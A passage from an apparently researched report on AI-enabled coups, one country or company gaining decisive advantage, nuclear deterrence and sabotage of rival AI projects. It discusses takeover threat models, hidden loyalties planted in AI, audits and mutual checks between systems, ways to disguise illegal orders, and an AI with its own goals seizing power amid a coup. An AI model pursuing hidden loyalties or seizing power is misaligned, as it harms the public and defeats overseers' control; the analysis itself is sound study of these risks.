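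An elected leader can instead remove the checks on power gradually. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades before it became authoritarian. Opponents usually have many chances to resist. In 2002, Venezuelan opponents detained President Hugo Chávez for two days, until loyal soldiers restored him to office.

AI could help such a leader at each step. Most governments have legal powers that they seldom use because they lack staff. With cheap AI workers, a government could check every tax return and building permit of its opponents for faults, and ignore the same faults among its friends. It could use AI systems that follow orders to replace election officials who might object. The leader could also send machines to clear protesters from the streets. Davidson expects a leader to use as little force as possible to keep looking legitimate, so the coup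 might not obviously happen on any single day.

The third route is to build a force outside the regular army. Raising a private army normally takes thousands of people and several years, so the government finds out. Automated factories could make it faster and easier to hide. In another scenario from *AI-Enabled Coups*, a company has used AI to build a vast robot industry. When the government tries to break it up, the company's head orders the factories to make small drones that can attack officials.

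This route demands the most from AI. AI systems have to design new weapons, factories have to run almost without people, and the government has to overlook or tolerate an industry that could become an army. The weak links that might slow economic growth, such as power plants and raw materials, would also slow this kind of takeover. Davidson himself said that a coup using a few automated factories and newly invented weapons relies on the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about AI.

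Davidson guessed that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was about 10%, and called the number "very made up". His reasoning involved two uncertain steps, each with a chance of perhaps 40%, which together would give 16%. He added that counting the company and presidential routes separately might raise the total.

### Would the plan work?

Armed forces may automate too slowly for a small group to take over a state this way. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that commercial AI succeeds under institutional conditions that war often lacks, and that ambitious plans for military automation tend to fail because conflict is complex and uncertain. Just Security's *Is AI the Right Sword for Democracy?* adds that making a military system predictable also makes it less useful in battle. Davidson expects armies to use hundreds of different specialised systems and doubts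 that a company could easily keep secret control over all of them.

These are good reasons to think machines won't soon fight whole wars alone, but weaker reasons to rule out a coup. Guarding a parliament or dispersing a crowd is easier than defeating another army, and plotters need only part of the armed forces. Slow automation would give legislators time to write rules for each new system, but a war, or the fear of one, could push governments to deploy machines before those rules were ready.

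Armies also buy from several suppliers, who would all have to join the plot. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 10% chance of delivering compromised machines. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that both do is 1%. If both used the same AI system to design their products, the chance could be close to 10%. So the number of independent AI developers matters more than the number of arms manufacturers, and this protection disappears if only one developer remains at the frontier. Having several suppliers also does nothing to stop a president whom all the machines openly obey.

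Opponents would have AI too. Courts, opposition parties and rival companies could use it to expose propaganda, challenge dubious decrees and find weaknesses in the plotters' plans. This would help most while a leader was still manoeuvring within the political system, and much less once the government had loyal robots, because opponents couldn't install their own software on them.

This objection also assumes that rival AI is nearly as good. Companies use new systems internally before releasing them, so a sharp acceleration in AI progress could leave opponents far behind unless outsiders get early access.

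Even plotters who took the capital would not yet control the country. Wolfgang Kapp, whose 1920 coup in Berlin collapsed amid a general strike, would have needed machines to run the railways, the waterworks and the ministries. A strike could still defeat a coup if AI can replace soldiers long before it can replace other workers, but it might achieve little if AI can replace both at about the same time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues, about concentrated power in general, that anyone who predicts permanent loss of control has to explain why the usual ways of correcting it would fail. For a coup, they would have to explain that AI had replaced the people who could strike, desert or refuse orders.

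A company head or a colonel would have the most trouble taking over a state, because officials are not used to obeying either of them. A president already gives officials orders every day, so they would have to recognise when to stop obeying, and by then the president might have replaced many of them.

The last obstacle is that AI systems might refuse to take part. A soldier may join a coup for fear of ending up on the losing side. An AI system that put the law first would not have that fear, so it wouldn't be swayed by a claim that everyone else had joined. An army of such systems could be harder to win over than a human one. But someone has to train the systems this way, and the plotters must not be able to retrain them or use an unrestricted version. A single group that controlled the training could prevent the refusal. Plotters could also disguise an illegal order, for instance by citing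 a state of emergency or a disputed election result.

### Proposed safeguards

Davidson and colleagues propose rules for what AI may do, technical measures to enforce them, and ways to spread access and authority. AI systems would follow the law and refuse to help anyone build hidden loyalties into AI. No single person would control enough military machines for a coup. Many junior officers could each command a few machines, so that a general would still have to persuade them. Alternatively, several officials could be required to approve large operations, perhaps with a court able to veto them.

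They also suggest, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. A leader would then need human soldiers to put down an uprising, which is when their refusal would matter most.

Independent auditors would examine AI systems, and the data and code used to train them, for hidden loyalties. Armies would use AI from several developers, and these systems could check one another. For example, one company's system could operate a robot while another's had the power to shut it down. Legislators from every major party, auditors and courts would get access to strategic and legal AI as good as the president's. The people who protect critical computer networks would get new hacking tools before anyone else so that they could repair weaknesses.

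Some companies and governments have adopted parts of this programme, though none of the following measures determines who may command a state's armed robots. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that forbids them to help any group seize illegitimate and sweeping control over society. The constitution covers the company's general-purpose models but not every specialised one. A California law that took effect the same month requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and protects certain employees who report serious dangers. It mainly addresses threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and does not single out coups. In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from general release because of its hacking abilities, and let selected organisations use it to strengthen their defences.

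### When one safeguard weakens another

Several of the proposals reduce one danger by increasing another.

| Safeguard | Danger it reduces | Danger it could increase |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent AI developers | Hidden loyalties and exclusive access | A race that leaves less time for safety |
| Government control over AI companies | A coup by a company | A coup by the head of government |
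| Wider access to powerful AI | Exclusive access | Misuse by criminals and foreign states |
| Outside audits | Hidden loyalties | Leaks, or tampering by a corrupt auditor |
| Remote off switches | Machines that join a coup | Plotters disabling the machines that defend the government |

The hardest trade-off to avoid is between limiting company power and limiting government power. Weak supervision leaves company heads with few limits, but a government that can order companies to change their systems can also order them to make those systems loyal to the president. In *AI-enabled coups*, an online discussion of Davidson and colleagues' work, a commenter warned that leaders might use the danger of a coup as an excuse to put their allies in charge of AI laboratories. Supervision by several bodies, including the legislature and the courts, would reduce this risk as long as one party didn't control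 them all.

A single national AI project raises the same problem. It could be easier to protect from foreign spies, and without domestic rivals it could spend more time on safety. But no other developer would be advanced enough to check its systems for hidden loyalties, and the army would depend on it for everything. Davidson thinks a very carefully designed project could still be safer than the loose arrangements of 2025, though he would prefer several regulated projects.

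Sharing access also creates problems. When Anthropic chose who could use Mythos for defence, it limited the number of potential attackers, but it also let a private company decide which organisations could prepare for attacks. Releasing the model to everyone would have removed that power but also given attackers access. Sharing strategic advice is easier to justify than sharing hacking tools, because an opposition party can use the advice to resist a coup and criminals gain less from it.

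AI that follows the law needs a way to decide what the law means. If a system follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, the writers gain too much power. If it always defers to a court, the judges could stage a coup by declaring themselves the government. If it relies on its own reading of the text, a clever lawyer may find a loophole. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing systems on a huge range of unlikely crises before deployment, but they have no general solution.

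AI systems that always obeyed the law could also prevent changes that most people would later welcome. Filan pointed out that the United States exists because American colonists illegally broke away from Britain. If a dictator wrote the laws, AI systems that strictly enforced them would make a justified revolt much harder. Davidson conceded that even a careful version of the rule might prevent too much change.

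Preventing coups could also affect the risk that AI systems seize power for themselves. Another commenter in the online discussion argued that if rule by a few people would be only a tenth as bad as rule by AI, a coup that ended the race between developers might be the lesser evil. A reply pointed out that most people would oppose the plotters, who would have to rely on AI with few people to supervise it. If the AI had goals of its own, the coup would give it an ideal opportunity to take power itself. Audits for hidden goals would help against both dangers, whether a plotter had planted the goals or they had arisen by accident in training.

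## Could one company or country gain power over all the others?

A successful coup gives its leaders control of one state, but other states still have their own armies, factories and AI. To rule them too, the leaders would need a decisive advantage over all of them combined. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that this was possible in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), he defined the advantage as one big enough for "complete world domination".

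Bostrom starts from the fact that rivals seldom reach the same point at the same time. When a technology improves slowly, a lead of a few months hardly matters. But if AI began to improve itself very quickly, the first project might complete that rapid improvement before the next one began it. To gain power over the others, it would also have to keep its methods secret long enough to use them, and turn better software into something that could defeat an army.

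The American monopoly on nuclear weapons shows how these last two conditions can fail. The United States was four years ahead of the Soviet Union, which tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. For most of that time the United States had no more than a few dozen bombs, and Soviet spies had already stolen much of the design.

### What a lead in time is worth

If a leader is L months ahead of a rival and capability doubles every D months, the leader is 2^(L/D) times as capable. A four-month lead makes it twice as capable if capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month.

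| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 4 months | 1.3 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 months | 1.5 | 3.4 | 128 |
| 14 months | 2.2 | 11 | 16,384 |

If the lead in time and the doubling time both stay constant, the leader stays ahead by the same factor. That factor grows only if the lead lengthens or the doublings come faster, as they would if AI sped up AI research enough. Ord warns that self-improving AI could greatly widen the gap in ability between the leader and a rival only a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes everything.

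The formula leaves out a lot. "16 times as capable" has a clear meaning for the number of AI workers the same chips can run, but not for strategy or weapons design. A follower with 16 times as many chips could run just as many workers. The lead is also temporary. If progress stalls, a rival four months behind catches up in four months, and a rival who steals the leader's model catches up at once.

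Turning AI capability into military force also takes time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in Situational Awareness (2024) that a lead in AI would bring military dominance. He cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition with better technology routed Iraq's large army in about 100 hours of ground fighting. But the coalition's weapons had taken decades to develop, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

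Hacking may be the fastest way to turn a lead in AI into coercive power, but defenders can use the same tools. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software weaknesses in June 2026, over 3.5 times the monthly record before Claude Mythos. Anthropic had shared that model with selected defenders. A company or country that kept a similar model secret could have exploited those weaknesses instead.

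### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also come to dominate the world without fighting anyone. Suppose a country with 30% of world output grows by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. It passes half of world output in under four years and reaches 90% in about 13. Over those 13 years, the other countries' combined output still grows by almost 50%. If they grew by 20% a year instead, the leader would need about 38 years to reach 90%.

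Forethought argues that such a gap might open by itself, because once AI can do both mental and physical work, a larger economy can build more AI workers and robots, and so may grow faster than a smaller one. Suppose two economies of sizes 60 and 40 start out growing by 6% and 4% a year, and each one's growth rate rises in proportion to its size. The larger would have 69% of their combined output after ten years and 93% after 16. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much.

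Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if every country got the technology at once, the other countries could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies, and the United States and its allies already have that much.

Forethought thinks the United States could gain power over all other countries on its own, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the US share from 25% to about 70%. Eight times 25% is 200%, so the eightfold rise has to apply to the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's. That ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the US about 73% of world output. Britain started from a far smaller share, so its rise is weak evidence of what an economy as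 large as America's could do.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models a leading and a following bloc that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. In the model, better AI spreads faster through the economy, wider use produces lessons that improve the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. The follower eventually caught up in about a fifth of 4,000 simulations run with different assumptions. The leader's income per person reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39% to 62% of simulations, depending on how long the initial head start lasted and how quickly investment responded.

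These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the values Sytsma chose for how strongly a lead in AI quality reinforces itself. Sytsma drew this strength evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so the lead was self-reinforcing in about 62% of all runs by assumption. More than three quarters of those runs reached the 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the others, so self-reinforcing runs made up 96% of those that reached it. The model therefore adds little evidence that a runaway lead is likely, but it shows that the outcome depends heavily on whether AI progress reinforces itself.

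It also suggests that followers should act early. Sytsma tested what would happen if the follower restricted the leader's access to chips and supply chains once the leader was five times richer. Even the strongest restrictions prevented the 100-fold gap in only about 12% of the runs with self-reinforcing AI, compared with 93% of the others. The model leaves out alliances, and assumes that AI can replace all human labour and does what its controllers want.

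### Why would the others go along with it?

Each country might keep trading with the leader because it would be worse off if it alone stopped. A small country that refused to buy the leader's AI would lose cheap medicine and software, and its refusal would hardly affect the leader. The followers could slow the leader down only by acting together, and each would be tempted to keep trading while the others stopped.

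Other countries would still have some bargaining power, because Forethought expects American AI companies to need foreign workers, factories and raw materials. For example, an AI system might direct workers in a German factory as they build robots, which would then be in Germany and could build more. If several American companies competed for the factory's business, its German owners could keep most of the gain. To prevent this, the US government would have to block the companies' sales to the factory, even though those sales made the US richer.

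Forethought considers this spread of technology the best objection to its argument. It tentatively concludes that a country could outgrow the rest only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others copying it. Democracies might not want to exclude one another, but an American-led bloc might try to exclude authoritarian states by extending its controls on chip exports. A small group that had seized the US government could also order companies to stop selling abroad.

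Members of such a bloc would have reason to worry about being left behind later themselves. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. A shared ideology might hold the bloc together, and a single country could use its government to stop its regions from breaking away.

A large economic lead would eventually become a military problem for other countries. If the leader had 90% of world output and spent 3% of its income on its armed forces, the others would together have to spend 27% of theirs to match it. Governments that expected this might threaten to sabotage the leader's data centres while they still could.

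Growth on Earth must slow eventually, which would give other countries a chance to catch up with the leader. The leader might prevent them from doing so by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest could turn a temporary lead into lock-in, an arrangement of power that becomes very hard to change for a very long time. Other countries might insist on dividing the resources in proportion to output, but a leader with 90% of output would still get 90% of the resources.

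A single company would find this much harder. Forethought imagines one with $1 trillion of factories and robots and a monopoly on the best AI, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. If the monopoly lasted nine months, the company's capital would have to double every month to overtake everyone else's. Forethought had estimated a doubling time of about a year once AI matched people, but later decided that faster doubling was more plausible after explosive progress in AI software. The company would also need its government to let it build an industry larger than the country's own.

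### How large are the gaps now?

The best publicly known model rarely stays the best for long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4. The typical leader has lasted about seven weeks, and the longest-lasting since GPT-4, OpenAI's o1, led for just over three months. These figures track individual models, so a company can lose the top place to its own next model. They also exclude systems that companies keep private.

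Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI. A challenger can therefore start from a model only a few months behind the best, as long as companies keep releasing open-weight models.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. More recent scores suggest a similar or slightly smaller gap. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, a score that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier.

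The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Google alone about 25%. Epoch AI puts their combined share at 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, and their share had fallen.

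The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. By one estimate, smugglers brought more than 100,000 advanced chips into China in 2024. That would add roughly a tenth to China's total, far too little to close the gap.

The five American owners had about 14 times as much computing power as all Chinese companies combined, yet the best Chinese models were only months behind. Copying and clever engineering have so far made up for most of the shortage. They may make up for less of it once AI systems do the research, because the number of those systems a country can run depends directly on its chips.

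Computing power is more evenly spread among AI developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates their computing power in December 2025 as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Developer | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
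| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

On these figures, the largest developer used less than a tenth of the world's AI computing power, and about three times as much as the smallest of the five. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, some of which compete with them. A developer that tried to dominate the others would therefore depend on suppliers that could cut off its computing power.

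### What holds a leader back?

Rivals have many ways to copy a leader's AI. They can hire the leader's staff, steal its files, or train their own systems on the answers its products give. Sometimes an announcement helps them too. Forethought notes that OpenAI made o1 much easier to imitate just by publishing a graph of how its performance improved with more computing.

Critics of Bostrom's argument often rely on rivals being able to copy the leader's AI. Kokotajlo (2019, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*) replies that a leader could gain a decisive advantage even if AI improves gradually, though he bases this mainly on historical analogies. The speed of copying matters most. If spies and engineers need six months to reproduce a new system, and capability doubles every month, the leader's latest system will be 64 times as capable as the copy by the time the copy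 works. AI could also speed up spying and reverse engineering, but the leader would have better AI for guarding its secrets.

No country makes advanced chips alone. The most advanced factories are mainly in Taiwan, and they use machines from the Dutch company ASML. An American leader in AI that broke with its allies would have to reproduce decades of their work, and a Chinese leader would have to do so without their help. In April 2026 Epoch AI reported that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by rated chip speed. Huawei's lead was partly due to a pause in Nvidia's official exports, and Nvidia was preparing to sell China a better chip.

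Forethought doubts that dependence on suppliers would stop a determined leader. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and could recover quickly if its economy doubled every year. But the damage would not be equal, because a country that lost its only source of new chips would be hurt most in the industry its lead depended on.

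Companies or countries that are behind can also pool their chips, money and researchers. They have to trust each other to do this, and the leader can offer some of them better terms for staying out. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, quotes a comparison between a country that alone had superintelligent AI and the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs. That conquest depended on a divided opposition as well as better weapons, since most of the soldiers who took the Aztec capital in 1521 came from local peoples who had sided with Spain.

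### Could AI defeat nuclear retaliation?

Great wealth has not given states power over rivals with nuclear weapons. By most estimates, the US economy is about a thousand times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States has been unable to make North Korea disarm. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani explains that deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. Attacking first is suicidal as long as both sides have this capability.

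An attacker could try to destroy the other side's weapons before it launches them, stop the launch order from getting through, or shoot down the missiles. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests AI could help most with finding the weapons. It might combine data from many sensors to make the ocean "transparent", so submarines could no longer hide. It might also find the trucks that carry mobile missiles. And it could create elaborate deceptions that leave a government unsure whether an attack is under way.

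A first strike meant to disarm a nuclear power would have to succeed almost completely. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains that the attacker would have to prevent a launch on warning, track every submarine and destroy them all within minutes, and destroy the mobile launchers. One submarine can carry enough warheads to devastate a country. If an attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and the chances were independent, it would destroy all ten only about 60% of the time. At 99% each, it would succeed about 90% of the time, which still leaves about a one in ten chance of catastrophe. An attacker could practise tracking submarines in peacetime but could never rehearse the whole attack.

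The defender can respond by adding submarines, decoys and backup communications. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that AI could help find such improvements, and that constant innovation could probably preserve the ability to retaliate, at the risk of an arms race. But changing a nuclear force usually takes a very long time. If AI made weapons research much faster, a defender might not finish its countermeasures before the next threat arrived. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that nuclear weapons would protect states without a comparable AI industry only temporarily.

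The time they gained would depend on factories as much as software. The attacker would also have to build sensors, interceptors and fast missiles in large numbers, and rivals would probably notice. A secret breakthrough in hacking would give less warning. A state that feared losing contact with its forces could let a machine order the launch, as the Soviet "dead hand" system was designed to do in part. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that this might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. Automatic launch would make an attack on the chain of command less useful, but a false alarm could start a war.

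Nuclear weapons protect a state from invasion much better than from being overtaken economically. Few would believe a government that threatened to start a nuclear war, and risk its own destruction, over a rival's economic growth. A leader in AI could therefore dominate trade, space and weaker countries while leaving nuclear states alone. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this "subnuclear dominance" and distinguishes it from a "strategic monopoly", in which one state could impose its will on nuclear powers too.

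Deterrence could also become unstable long before anyone could defeat it. At RAND workshops covered by Government Executive (2018), experts on AI and nuclear security concluded that even a modest improvement in tracking a state's missiles might make that state feel much less secure, and could lead it to build more weapons or consider striking first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that faster military decisions would leave less time to correct a mistake or use a hotline.

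AI may make such misjudgements more likely because its capability is hard to measure. Governments can count a rival's planes and missiles, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that they can't count AI capability this way, and that current tests of it are imprecise. A state might strike because it wrongly believed that its own weapons would soon be useless, or that it could destroy all of its rival's weapons.

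## What would keep a balance of power stable?

A country that is falling behind in AI could have reason to attack even if it judges its situation correctly. War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both would do better to agree in advance on a division that reflects their relative strength. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational governments sometimes fail to do this.

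Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. One has a 70% chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 10. The stronger state can expect 60 from fighting and the weaker one 20. Any split that gives the stronger state between 60 and 80 is better for both than war.

According to Fearon, states can miss such a deal because each has secrets about its own strength and reasons to mislead the other, or because nobody can force them to keep a bargain. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, this second obstacle, the commitment problem, also made elites' promises to the poor worthless. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that it also explains wars over indivisible things, which might include sole control of the most powerful AI. The two sides could avoid fighting by drawing lots, weighted by their chances of winning a war, but the loser might then go to war anyway.

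### When a declining power attacks

Suppose one side is getting weaker relative to its rival. It attacks now if:

p − a > (1 − d) + d(p′ + b)

Here p is its chance of winning a war this year, and p′ is its chance from next year on, after its rival has grown stronger. Its cost of war is a and its rival's is b, both as shares of what is at stake. The weight it gives to the future is d. If d is 0.95, a gain next year is worth 95% as much to it as the same gain today.

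The left-hand side is what the declining side can expect from attacking at once, and the right-hand side is the most it can get from peace. The rival could let it keep everything this year, which has a weight of 1 − d. From next year on, the rival could get 1 − p′ − b by fighting and won't accept less, so the declining side can keep at most p′ + b.

Suppose the declining side's current chance of winning a war (p) is 0.7, each side's cost of war is 0.1, and the discount factor (d) is 0.95. Attacking is then worth 0.6 to the declining side. If its chance of winning will fall only to 0.6, peace is worth about 0.72 and it has no reason to attack. If its chance will fall to 0.3, peace is worth 0.43 and it attacks. It attacks whenever its chance will fall below about 0.48. Very patient states attack if the coming fall in their chance of winning is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war.

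This inequality is a simplified form of Powell's condition for preventive war. In Powell's model, war destroys a fraction of the prize, while here each side loses a fixed amount. In both, the declining side keeps whatever peace saves. In Fearon's model, the rising side sets the later terms and concedes only p′ − a, just enough to prevent a war. The turning point then rises to about 0.68, so a fall of just over two percentage points is enough to cause an attack. The declining side attacks because it expects to have to accept a bad peace, even if it doesn't fear an invasion.

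The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. Suppose the declining side's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.3 in equal yearly steps, and the rising side concedes everything until the fall is complete. With the same costs and d as before, and the more generous later terms, the declining side attacks if the fall takes seven years but narrowly prefers peace if it takes eight. AI progress could cause such a shift within months. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and finds a significant risk of war before any state builds it, mostly because of the commitment problem.

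History gives the theory mixed support. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while American nuclear weapons still far outnumbered Soviet ones. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower wondered whether the endless cost of deterrence might oblige the country to start a war at the best moment. He never did, which suggests that war would have done great harm, or that leaders have scruples the models leave out. The inequality is therefore more useful for identifying what makes war more likely than for predicting when one will happen.

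Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that the theory doesn't explain how fighting would solve the commitment problem. Fearon and Powell assume that the winner settles the dispute for good. But bombing a rival's data centres might only delay its AI programme, and the attacker would face the same decision again once the rival had rebuilt them.

### Five conditions for controllers of AI

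A balance of power is stable if no controller can gain by trying to dominate the rest. The models suggest four conditions for this, and AI adds a fifth, that the machines do what their controllers want.

| Condition | How advanced AI could help | How advanced AI could harm |
|---|---|---|
| No sudden shifts in strength | Followers copy new systems faster | Self-improving AI turns a small lead into a large one |
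| Visible capabilities | AI inspectors check a site without revealing its secrets | Companies and states keep their best systems private |
| Defence not much harder than attack | Defenders find and repair software weaknesses | Attackers exploit weaknesses before slow organisations repair them |
| Retaliation that survives a first strike | Better decoys and backup communications | Better tracking of submarines and mobile missiles |
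| AI that obeys its controllers | AI systems test one another for hidden goals | A disobedient system breaks its controller's promises |

A bargain can cause a sudden shift in power. Powell's example is the Golan Heights, high ground that makes whoever holds it stronger in the next dispute. Advanced chips are similar, because a country that obtains them in a trade deal can use them to build AI that strengthens its position in the next negotiation. Small concessions need not lead to war. In one of Powell's models, if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, war becomes certain only if a single concession raises the rival's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points. Selling chips in small batches should therefore be safer than handing over a complete frontier model.

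Hidden strength can also cause a war. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Fearon explains that Japan couldn't correct Russia's mistake, because Russia wouldn't have believed claims alone, and proof would have revealed Japan's plans. A government with a powerful hacking system would have the same difficulty. If it demonstrated the system on a rival's network, the rival could repair the weakness it had exploited.

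An advantage to striking first can also make a balance of power less stable. Suppose again that war costs each side 10% of the prize's value. If a state has a 55% chance of winning when it strikes first and a 45% chance when its rival does, any division that gives it between 45% and 55% of the prize will hold. If its chances are 65% and 40%, no division will hold, because at least one side can always gain by attacking. Fearon doubts that the advantage is often this large, but even a smaller one leaves fewer deals that both sides would keep.

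Attacking does more harm to the attacker if the other side can still retaliate after a first strike. In the earlier example, if retaliation raised the declining side's losses from attacking from 0.1 to 0.5, it would stay at peace even if its chance of winning were about to fall from 70% to 10%.

Fearon and Powell mostly treat a state as a single decision-maker, and they assume its forces obey. If an army's AI had goals of its own, or secretly served someone else, the government could sincerely promise peace and still be unable to deliver it. Rivals who suspected this would have less reason to accept the government's promises.

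### Deterrence by sabotage

If a rising power can't promise restraint, its rivals could try to stop it from rising. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose this in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect major powers to sabotage any project that could give one state a monopoly on superintelligence, and hope the threat will deter such projects. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after nuclear "mutual assured destruction".

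A state would start by spying on its rival. It could then corrupt the rival's training data or make its chips fail more often. It could also attack a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Large data centres are hard to hide or protect. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, building one underground could take three to five times as long as usual and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

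Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this kind of deterrence already exists by default but needs maintenance. They say governments should agree on what each level of sabotage means, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also want governments to build data centres far from cities and promise not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. Later, governments could add inspections and off-switches that several countries control together.

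Critics doubt that the threat would work. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. In their reply, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) propose fully automated AI research as the line. They add that vague lines can deter too, since no state has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack, even though nobody knows exactly what response that would bring.

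Automation is gradual, though. A rival would have to decide whether to act when AI did 60% of the research or wait until it did 90%, and it might not know those figures. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stresses that the scheme depends on rivals being able to detect dangerous progress and stop it in time.

People also disagree about how much time there would be to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja report David Abecassis's objection that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. They answer that most projections range from months to years. The 17 months in Chan and colleagues' example would give a rival enough time if it noticed the start, but perhaps not if it noticed only the last few weeks.

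Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue, in a passage Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that the threat of sabotage may not deter a state, because giving up its project loses it about as much as having the project sabotaged. Suppose a project costs 1, would be worth 10 if it succeeded, and faces an 80% chance of successful sabotage. It's still worth 2 on average, which is more than it costs, so the state goes ahead. The threat deters the state only if sabotage works more than 90% of the time, or if the state would lose something besides the project.

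Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even if it didn't stop the project. The state would have to spend heavily on protection, might choose less dangerous research methods, and would reveal its intentions if it refused to negotiate. This is a reasonable argument that the threat could slow a race, but that is a weaker claim than the original one, that no state could expect to finish.

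Secrecy can also make deterrence less stable. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, and *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that this gives saboteurs useful cover. But sabotage that nobody notices doesn't deter anyone, and a government that expects sabotage may mistake an ordinary failure for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say the threat of sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who carried it out. The risk of losing a project can deter a government in this way, but a government that can't identify its attacker may retaliate against the wrong country.

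*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that the arrangement is stable only if every side can see and sabotage the others' projects well enough. Better security could therefore make it less stable. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking, only missile strikes could stop them. Countries with weak AI programmes might lose hope even sooner. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a state such as Russia might prefer a preventive war if it could neither steal nor disrupt its rivals' best models, though they blame this on the race, not on their proposal.

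Lonergan (2025) argues in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that claims that AI will transform deterrence contain a great deal of hype. If AI gives no state a decisive advantage, sabotaging a rival's AI projects would risk war without preventing anything worse. If AI might give a state such an advantage, sabotage could delay the rival, but the attacker would have to repeat it each time the rival rebuilt. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves present sabotage as a way to delay a dangerous race for some years, until governments can verify what their rivals are doing.

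### Limits, shared projects or wide access

Governments could agree to limit AI development and check that everyone complied. *Superintelligence Strategy* dismisses voluntary pauses, because armies want the abilities that would trigger a pause, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Verification is easier for AI than for most software, because training the largest models takes huge numbers of chips. Satellites can spot large data centres, and tamper-evident cameras can confirm that the chips are still there. A chip can also estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from known places. It can shut down if its licence expires.

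Inspectors who examine a rival's code might steal its secrets, so *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI systems could inspect the code instead and report only whether the rival obeyed the rules. Both sides would need to trust the inspecting system, and neither could safely let the other build it alone.

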